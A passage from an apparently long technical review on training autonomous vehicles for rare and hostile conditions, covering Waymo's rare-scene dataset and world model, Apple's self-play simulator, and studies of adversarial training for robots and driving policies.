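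Waymo has also published *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a set of 4,021 difficult driving scenes with video from eight cameras, split into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Xu, Lin and colleagues give the total length as about 12 hours, but at the 20 seconds per scene that they state, it would be about 22 hours. The scenes include animals and furniture on the road, cyclists losing control, and police or fire engines blocking the way.

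To find such scenes, the researchers combined fixed rules with a large language model that can interpret pictures. In one trial, this program searched 6.4 million miles of driving and selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then checked the selection and kept only about 30% of it, roughly 0.03% of the original driving. They rejected the rest as not rare enough, an example of the selection errors described above.

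Driving in rare scenes is hard to score because several responses may be reasonable. Trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment in each scene. A model that predicts a path close to one of these gets that path's score. If the prediction falls outside a permitted distance, the score drops steeply, but never below 4. In fast traffic, for example, the prediction may be up to one metre to the side of the rated path after three seconds. If the rated path scored 10, a prediction 1.1 metres to the side would score about 7.9 at that point, and one 1.5 metres to the side would score 3.2, which is below the minimum of 4.

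Most teams use the collection to compare finished models, and only Waymo itself appears to have measured the gain from training on it. Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the training scenes raised a model's score from 7.14 to 7.22 on a separate internal set of rare scenes. Adding more cameras raised it by about as much, to 7.30, and having the model produce several predictions for each scene raised it to 7.39.

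That is weak evidence for the value of rare scenes. The researchers ran the experiment to check that their score gave sensible results, and they give no margin of error. They also don't say what driving data the original model had seen. If it had seen little, 2,037 ordinary scenes might have helped just as much. The model didn't control a car in the test, and the researchers didn't test it on ordinary scenes, so they would have missed any drop in performance there.

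The public ranking also doesn't show whether training on the rare scenes helps, because AutoVLA, HMVLM and Poutine all trained on them. HMVLM used Waymo's scenes alone and scored 7.736. AutoVLA added two other collections and scored 7.556. Poutine added one and scored 7.986, but it also used reinforcement learning with the raters' score as its reward. *HERMES* (2026) describes a later system that trains on the same scenes with additional labels.

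### Simulated drivers that learn from one another

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Apple researchers Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) generated difficult traffic without designing any difficult scenes. They had one neural network control up to 150 simulated road users on a map at once. Each road user got points for reaching its destination and lost points for collisions, running red lights or braking too hard. In this method, called self-play, a model learns by interacting with copies of itself. As the copies get better at driving, the traffic around each of them becomes more demanding.

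If all the copies had behaved alike, they would have learned to deal with only one kind of driver. The researchers therefore gave each road user its own mix of priorities, so that most were careful, some tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The network received the priorities of the road user it was controlling but not those of the others, so it had to learn to handle unpredictable behaviour.

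The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 of these worlds in parallel. In less than ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors, the drivers covered 1.6 billion kilometres. At the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, the training would have cost less than $8,000. The drivers had only 136 kilometres of road, spread over eight maps that the simulator randomly stretched, skewed and flipped.

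Even in this simulator, ordinary scenes became a problem. As the drivers improved, more of their experience consisted of orderly driving in a straight line, from which the network learned almost nothing. The researchers therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those in which an action had turned out clearly better or worse than the network predicted. Apple's method thus depends on selection as well as generation, but it selects moments from which the network can still learn, and these need not be dangerous.

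### Results on simulated benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished driver on three benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier result on each. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenarios that start from real recorded scenes but last only 8 to 14 seconds.

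The driver had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers examined every collision and judged that only five, all in Waymax, were avoidable and the driver's fault. Most of the others happened because the benchmark placed a road user on top of the car at the start, or because another simulated vehicle drove into the car. The researchers published videos of the collisions so others can check these judgements.

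All three benchmarks are simulations, including the two based on real recordings. The researchers write that their driver did well "amidst human drivers", but rule-based programs controlled the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax, these cars followed the paths of recorded human drivers, which isn't the same as sharing the road with people who react.

In the Gigaflow simulator, the driver averaged over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Every other road user was a copy of the same driver, and for this test the researchers had set all of them to put safety first. The result therefore isn't comparable with American drivers' average of about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police.

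The driver also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, with some added noise, whereas a real car has to work them out from camera images. Gigaflow represents fixed obstacles as parked vehicles. Self-play could therefore prepare a car for someone who cuts in or runs a red light, but it couldn't teach the car to recognise a sofa. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked "entirely in simulation" and that claims about real roads will have to wait for methods of transferring the driver to them.

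The benchmarks also do not show that generated traffic is better training material than recordings. The earlier systems differed from Apple's in design and training method, and experts had written some of them largely by hand.

### Later work on self-play

Another team has since tried a similar approach for the Estonian city of Tartu. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the resulting drivers fell short of Gigaflow's results on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the rewards at traffic lights, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Self-play naturally carries the risk of that last fault, since a driver trained only with copies of itself may rely on other cars to give way as the copies do.

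Longer training doesn't necessarily solve this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that drivers trained for up to 100 billion steps of self-play, about a tenth of Gigaflow's total, did not adapt reliably to traffic controlled by a different program. The paper attributes Gigaflow's better results to the varied priorities of its simulated drivers, which suggests that this variety matters as much as the number of kilometres driven. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a model trained on human driving to reward simulated drivers for behaving more like people. This again requires recordings, but no one has to search them for rare events.

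Researchers have also begun to give self-play drivers images instead of exact positions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes Gigapixel, a simulator that produces simple camera-like views fast enough for large-scale training. The paper uses a form of DAgger because reinforcement learning would need too much experience to train a model of this size.

### The Waymo World Model

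A generator that produces realistic images could add the strange objects that self-play lacks. In February, Waymo (2026) announced such a system, the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce laser-scanner readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or see what would have happened if the car had taken a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a truck facing the wrong way. The system can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

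These are the company's descriptions of what the system can produce. The announcement gives no collision rates for cars trained with or without the generated scenes, and no measurement of how closely the generated laser readings match real ones. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, but that figure covers its simulations in general.

The scenes look convincing, but Mohamed and Huang's fog pictures also looked realistic and didn't improve detection in real fog. A model trained on videos might show a snow-covered bridge accurately but show a car sliding the wrong distance on it. Waymo could check some of this against its collection of rare scenes, which covers animals on the road, flooding and roadside fires.

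It isn't clear how much of the system's use is for training rather than testing. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo's technology will train on the generated scenes, while the company's announcement also calls them "a more rigorous safety benchmark". Generated scenes can be useful for testing even if they are poor training material. If a simulated car hits the elephant, engineers can look for the fault and fix it without training on the generated scene.

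## Training against an opponent, and its cost in ordinary conditions

Some of the simulated drivers in Apple's self-play experiment ran red lights, but none was trying to cause a crash. Someone who jams a receiver or tampers with a camera image wants the vehicle to fail and can look for whatever makes it fail. Adversarial training prepares a model for this by training it on inputs or situations chosen to make the current version go wrong. In experiments with altered sensor readings, adversarial training made robots worse at their ordinary work, but policies trained against another car in a simulator often crashed less in ordinary traffic too.

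### An opponent and bad luck

An opponent may well change tactics once a model has learned to handle the old ones, whereas fog doesn't change in response to training. Suppose one in 1,000 possible small changes to a camera picture makes a robot turn the wrong way. If such changes occur at random, the robot errs on average once in 1,000 pictures. An opponent who finds the harmful change can use it every time. In the opening section's break-even calculation, p, the share of rare conditions, depended only on where the robot is used. With an opponent, p also depends on what the opponent has discovered.

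A deliberate disturbance can also do damage because it lasts a long time or covers much of the picture. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), a study of robots that act on camera images and written instructions, therefore compares deliberate disturbances with matched ones not designed to fool the robot. Without this control, testers can't tell how much of the harm comes from the opponent's skill.

### The training objective

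Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E[max over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here x is an input such as a camera picture, y is the correct answer, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and δ is the change the opponent adds to the input. L is the loss, and E is the average over the training examples. The developer decides which changes to permit. For pictures, a common rule is that no colour value may change by more than ε steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

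Training alternates between two steps. The program first holds the model fixed and searches for the permitted change to the image that raises the loss most. It then keeps that change and adjusts the model's parameters to improve its output on the altered image. The next search targets the improved model, so the simulated opponent adapts too. Training with random noise would use the average loss over random changes instead of the maximum loss.

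Changes outside the permitted set never enter the objective, so training doesn't reward the model for resisting them. Suppose a model treats any positive score as "path clear", a certain picture scores 3, and each step of change can lower the score by 1. The model withstands every change at ε = 2, but at ε = 4 an opponent can push the score down to −1. A strip of tape across the lens also falls outside the set, because it alters a few pixels by far more than two steps, even though most of the picture stays the same. Some protection may carry over to such cases, but the developer has to test for it. Even within the set, the search is approximate, so a more thorough opponent may find a change that it missed.

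The objective also suggests why performance might suffer in ordinary conditions. If a lane edge is only three steps brighter than the road, an opponent who can change every value by two steps can erase it. The model therefore does best by ignoring such faint edges, even though they are useful when there is no opponent.

### A robot that follows its operator

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured how much adversarial training worsens performance in ordinary conditions. They used a real robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognises the hand gestures that switch following on or off. Another uses 541 distances from a laser scanner to choose one of seven movements.

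The researchers trained the gesture network with ε = 0 (ordinary training), 1 and 2, and ran each version in seven scenarios, including one in direct sunlight and one with the operator in a surgical mask. The first two versions each made two mistakes that wrongly switched the robot on or off. The version trained with ε = 2 made 18, spread over all seven scenarios, although people can't see a change of two steps. Lechner and colleagues call such isolated mistakes transient errors, in which the network gets one input wrong but nearly identical ones right. Conditional errors cluster in particular situations, and systematic errors affect every input.

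The researchers used a generalised method for the laser network that protects whole sets of readings. The network had to learn never to drive forward when an object was less than 20 centimetres ahead. At level 1, this rule applied only if three neighbouring laser rays registered the object, while at level 2 one ray was enough. Level 3 also covered a wider range of readings from the other rays. The method calculates an upper limit on the loss over each set, so it can guarantee that the network obeys the rule.

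| Safety training | Accuracy on separate scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The failures at levels 1 and 2 were conditional errors that occurred only while the robot was driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covers. Lechner and colleagues also prove, under several assumptions, that the expected error is at least as large outside the protected sets as inside them.

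Seven scenarios are too few to measure small differences, but a fall from seven successes to none is unlikely to be chance. None of the scenarios included an attack, so they show how much the safety training hurt performance in ordinary conditions but not how well it protected the network. The researchers did find altered readings that made the network without safety training choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away.

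A developer could enforce this particular rule more simply with a hand-written check that blocks any forward command when a ray reads less than 20 centimetres and leaves the network's other decisions alone. Camera pictures are harder to protect because nobody can write a short rule for identifying which ones show a gesture.

In the gesture experiment, the researchers retrained only the last few layers of the network. At ε = 2, it classified just 32.5% of the altered training pictures correctly, about the same as random guessing among three classes. The network had lost accuracy without learning to resist the changes, so its 18 mistakes don't show how much accuracy a network would lose if the training did protect it.

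### What the follow-up revised

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether larger networks and better training methods would reduce the accuracy that adversarial training loses in ordinary conditions. They trained 456 models for three tasks: recognising gestures, following a person by laser, and steering a simulated car.

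For the gesture task, they retrained every layer. They measured accuracy under attack with changes of up to eight steps, and ordinary accuracy on a newly collected set of pictures. These are some of the results:

| Network and training | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50, ε = 1 | 18.9% | 86.1% |
| ResNet50, ε = 2 | 55.3% | 76.0% |
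| Small vision transformer, ordinary training | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary training | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large vision transformer, ε = 8, with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

A vision transformer is a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Weight perturbation disturbs both the network's input and its parameters during training.

In the ResNet50 rows, training on one-step changes gave little protection against eight-step ones, so the size of the changes used in training matters. The last row is the most important revision of the 2021 result, because the large transformer became highly resistant to attack without losing ordinary accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy was still about five points below that of the small transformer with ordinary training, which is the fairer comparison for a developer free to choose either.

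How much those five points matter depends on how often attacks occur. By the break-even formula from the opening section, switching from the ordinary ResNet50 to the ε = 2 version is worthwhile only if opponents alter more than about 25% of the pictures. Switching from the small transformer to the protected large one is worthwhile if they alter more than about 5.5%. These shares are rough because the two accuracies come from different sets of pictures.

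Lechner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the harm to ordinary accuracy outweighs the added robustness by an order of magnitude. The driving task supports this conclusion better than the gesture task does. A network learned from a human driver to steer by camera, and the researchers counted how often the car left the road in a simulator. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without a crash. When adversarial training used large changes to the images, no network could drive safely. Adversarial training also made every design worse in autumn and night conditions, which were absent from the training data. Practice against pixel changes evidently didn't prepare the car for natural changes in its surroundings.

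But the driving experiment didn't include the remedy that had worked best on gestures. Its transformer had 2 million parameters, compared with 304 million in the large gesture network, and the researchers tried weight perturbation only on a different, smaller design. Size may well be important. Theoretical work that they cite suggests that to fit n examples smoothly, each consisting of d numbers, a network needs at least n × d parameters. For about 1,800 gesture pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, that comes to roughly 360 million. (The true requirement is probably much lower, because neighbouring pixels are so similar.)

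Accuracy improved least on the laser task. Wider networks gained a few points at most, and none with safety training reached the 80% that the researchers consider necessary on the real robot.

Newer results on robot arms suggest that resistance to attack has improved since then. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reports that the success rate of its policies under an attack on two cameras rose from 22.2% to 87.2% on one set of tasks and from 10.0% to 68.6% on another. The defence came from training on different tasks. These figures neither confirm nor overturn the 2022 driving result, because they don't measure how much a defence reduces performance in ordinary use, and because moving objects on a table is not navigation.

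### Another car as the opponent

An opponent can also act in the scene instead of on the sensors, for example by cutting in front of the car. Good results in normal traffic don't guarantee that a driving model can handle such behavior. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, scored above 0.8 in ordinary simulated traffic and considerably lower among hostile vehicles.

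Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a driving policy against such an opponent in *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training. Each cycle starts with a nine-second recording of real traffic. A forecasting model generates 32 paths that one other vehicle might take, and the program chooses one that is plausible and likely to lead to a collision with the policy's car, based on how the policy drove through the scene before. The policy then drives through the altered scene and trains by reinforcement learning. The program records this drive and uses it to choose a path the next time the scene comes up. The opponent therefore adapts between drives, but during a drive it follows its chosen path whatever the policy does.

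*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) points out that this kind of training differs from replaying recorded traffic mainly in its choice of scenes. CAT therefore resembles Waymo's selection of difficult scenes, except that it alters the scenes to target the learner's current weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 scenes and tested on 100 others, first as recorded and then with attacks generated against the policy under test:

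| Training | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Crashes, altered scenes | Route completed, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Attacks by fixed rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks generated once, in advance | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

CAT reduced crashes in ordinary scenes by about six in 100 and barely affected how much of the route the car completed. The policy trained on rule-based attacks crashed less than the one trained on recorded traffic, but it completed much less of the route. Its 22% reduction in crashes shrinks to about 8% per unit of route completed.

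This is compatible with the Lechner studies because the starting points were different. The ordinary driving networks in those studies hardly ever crashed in familiar conditions, so adversarial training could do little there except harm. Zhang and colleagues' policy crashed in a fifth of ordinary scenes, so it had much more room to improve. Practice with hostile cars is also useful in ordinary traffic because other drivers do cut in, whereas ordinary drives never include pixel changes designed to fool the network. Training a nearly faultless driving policy with CAT would help show which explanation matters more.

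### Facing a different opponent

CAT's altered test scenes came from the same generator as its training scenes. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested policies against both familiar and unfamiliar opponents in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They compared CAT and a rule-based generator with their own system, SAGE, which lets the user choose how aggressive the other car is.

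| Training | Collisions in CAT's scenes | Collisions in rule-based scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Rule-based attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% |

The policy trained with CAT and the one trained with fixed rules each did best on attacks from its own generator. Each also handled the other generator's attacks better than the policy trained on recorded traffic did, so some of the protection carried over. But training with CAT reduced collisions by about 16 points in CAT's own scenes and only seven in the rule-based ones, so a developer who tests only against the training opponent would overestimate the benefit.

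SAGE came a close second in both columns, perhaps because its training varied more. Nie and colleagues gradually made its attacks more aggressive and more frequent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

They also found signs of excessive caution in the CAT-trained policy. In SAGE's scenes, it drove 22% slower on average than the policy trained on recorded traffic and completed less of its route, 58% compared with 62%. The SAGE-trained policy drove slightly faster than both and completed 69%.

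### Realistic behaviour and a way out

Zhang and colleagues consider CAT's generated paths consistent with human driving because they come from a model trained on real traffic. But *RCG* (2025) argues that CAT concentrates too much on getting close to a collision, which often makes the other car behave unrealistically. This is plausible because CAT multiplies the probability of each path by its likelihood of causing a collision, so a path with a 1% probability that is certain to hit the learner is chosen over one with a 50% probability and a 1% chance of a hit.

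Nie and colleagues scored unnatural behaviour on a scale where lower is better. CAT scored 8.9, and SAGE, at its most aggressive, scored 1.4. The comparison favours SAGE because its training penalised unnatural behaviour. However, CAT's cars also crossed road lines far more often, and line crossings are easier to judge objectively.

A realistic manoeuvre can still make a crash unavoidable. If a car swerves into the learner from the next lane and every possible response ends in a crash, the learner gets the same penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn which response was better. It may instead learn to drive slowly everywhere.

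Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, addressed this by having a rule-based expert drive through the generated scenes, then fine-tuning the generator towards attacks the expert could survive. The number of scenes without a solution fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The scenes remained about as dangerous, with the shortest time to collision in each averaging 0.58 seconds.

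However, the expert receives the exact future positions of the other vehicles, so it may solve a scene that is impossible for a driver who has to guess where they will go. A solvable scene can also look impossible if the expert crashes where a better driver would have found a way out.

Mei and colleagues then compared four training methods on 98 test scenes. The last method also predicted which scenes the current policy would fail and trained on those more often.

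| Training | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Crashes, altered scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Solvable attacks, matched to the policy | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

CAT again reduced crashes in ordinary scenes, but by less than three percentage points, compared with six and a half originally. Making the attacks solvable prevented about one more crash per 98 ordinary scenes, which is well within the variation between training runs. This isn't surprising, since only about 4% of the attacks had been unsolvable. Matching scenes to the policy seems to have helped more, preventing a further three crashes.

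Mei and Nie worked on both studies, so the two don't confirm each other independently. But *Adv-BMT* (2025), which trained on equal numbers of recorded scenes and generated collisions, also reports improvements in both ordinary and hostile traffic. Most of the recent evidence therefore suggests that training against hostile vehicles doesn't have to make ordinary driving worse, at least for policies that still crash often. All of this evidence comes from simulators. Even the best policy in Mei and colleagues' table crashed in more than one in ten ordinary nine-second scenes, which is far too often for a real road.

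### Recorded and generated attacks

A recording of a real attack can capture effects that are hard to simulate, such as a receiver's readings during spoofing. But the attacker chose the recorded tactics to defeat an earlier system. When a developer replays the recording to a new model, the attack can't change in response, so the model trains as if the interference were accidental. Battlefield recordings also go out of date as both sides change their equipment.

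Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much worse a policy performs when the attacks it trains on can't adapt. They trained one policy on attacks that the program had generated in advance against recorded human driving, similar to an archive of attacks on older systems. It crashed in 17.2% of ordinary scenes and 37.0% of altered ones, compared with 13.4% and 28.2% for CAT, which kept updating its attacks. Both policies trained on generated attacks, so the comparison measures the value of keeping attacks current, not the value of using real ones.

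A generator can only produce the kinds of attack its designers allowed for. CAT alters the path of one vehicle and leaves out hostile pedestrians and cyclists. It will never produce interference with the car's satellite receiver, however long it runs. A developer could learn of that possibility from a single recording, just as one road test revealed the frozen phone, and would then know what to generate.

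*RCG* applies a similar approach to traffic, basing its generated conflicts on the structure of real crashes. This should make the other cars' behaviour more believable. But most crashes are accidents, so they may provide little evidence of how a driver would behave when trying to cause one.

A developer could compare the two sources directly by training three versions of a model on equal numbers of samples, one on attacks recorded up to a certain date, one on generated attacks, and one on generated variations of the recorded attacks. The developer would then test each version on attacks recorded after that date. The test would also include ordinary journeys, because a vehicle that stopped at the first odd sensor reading could survive every attack and still be useless for deliveries.
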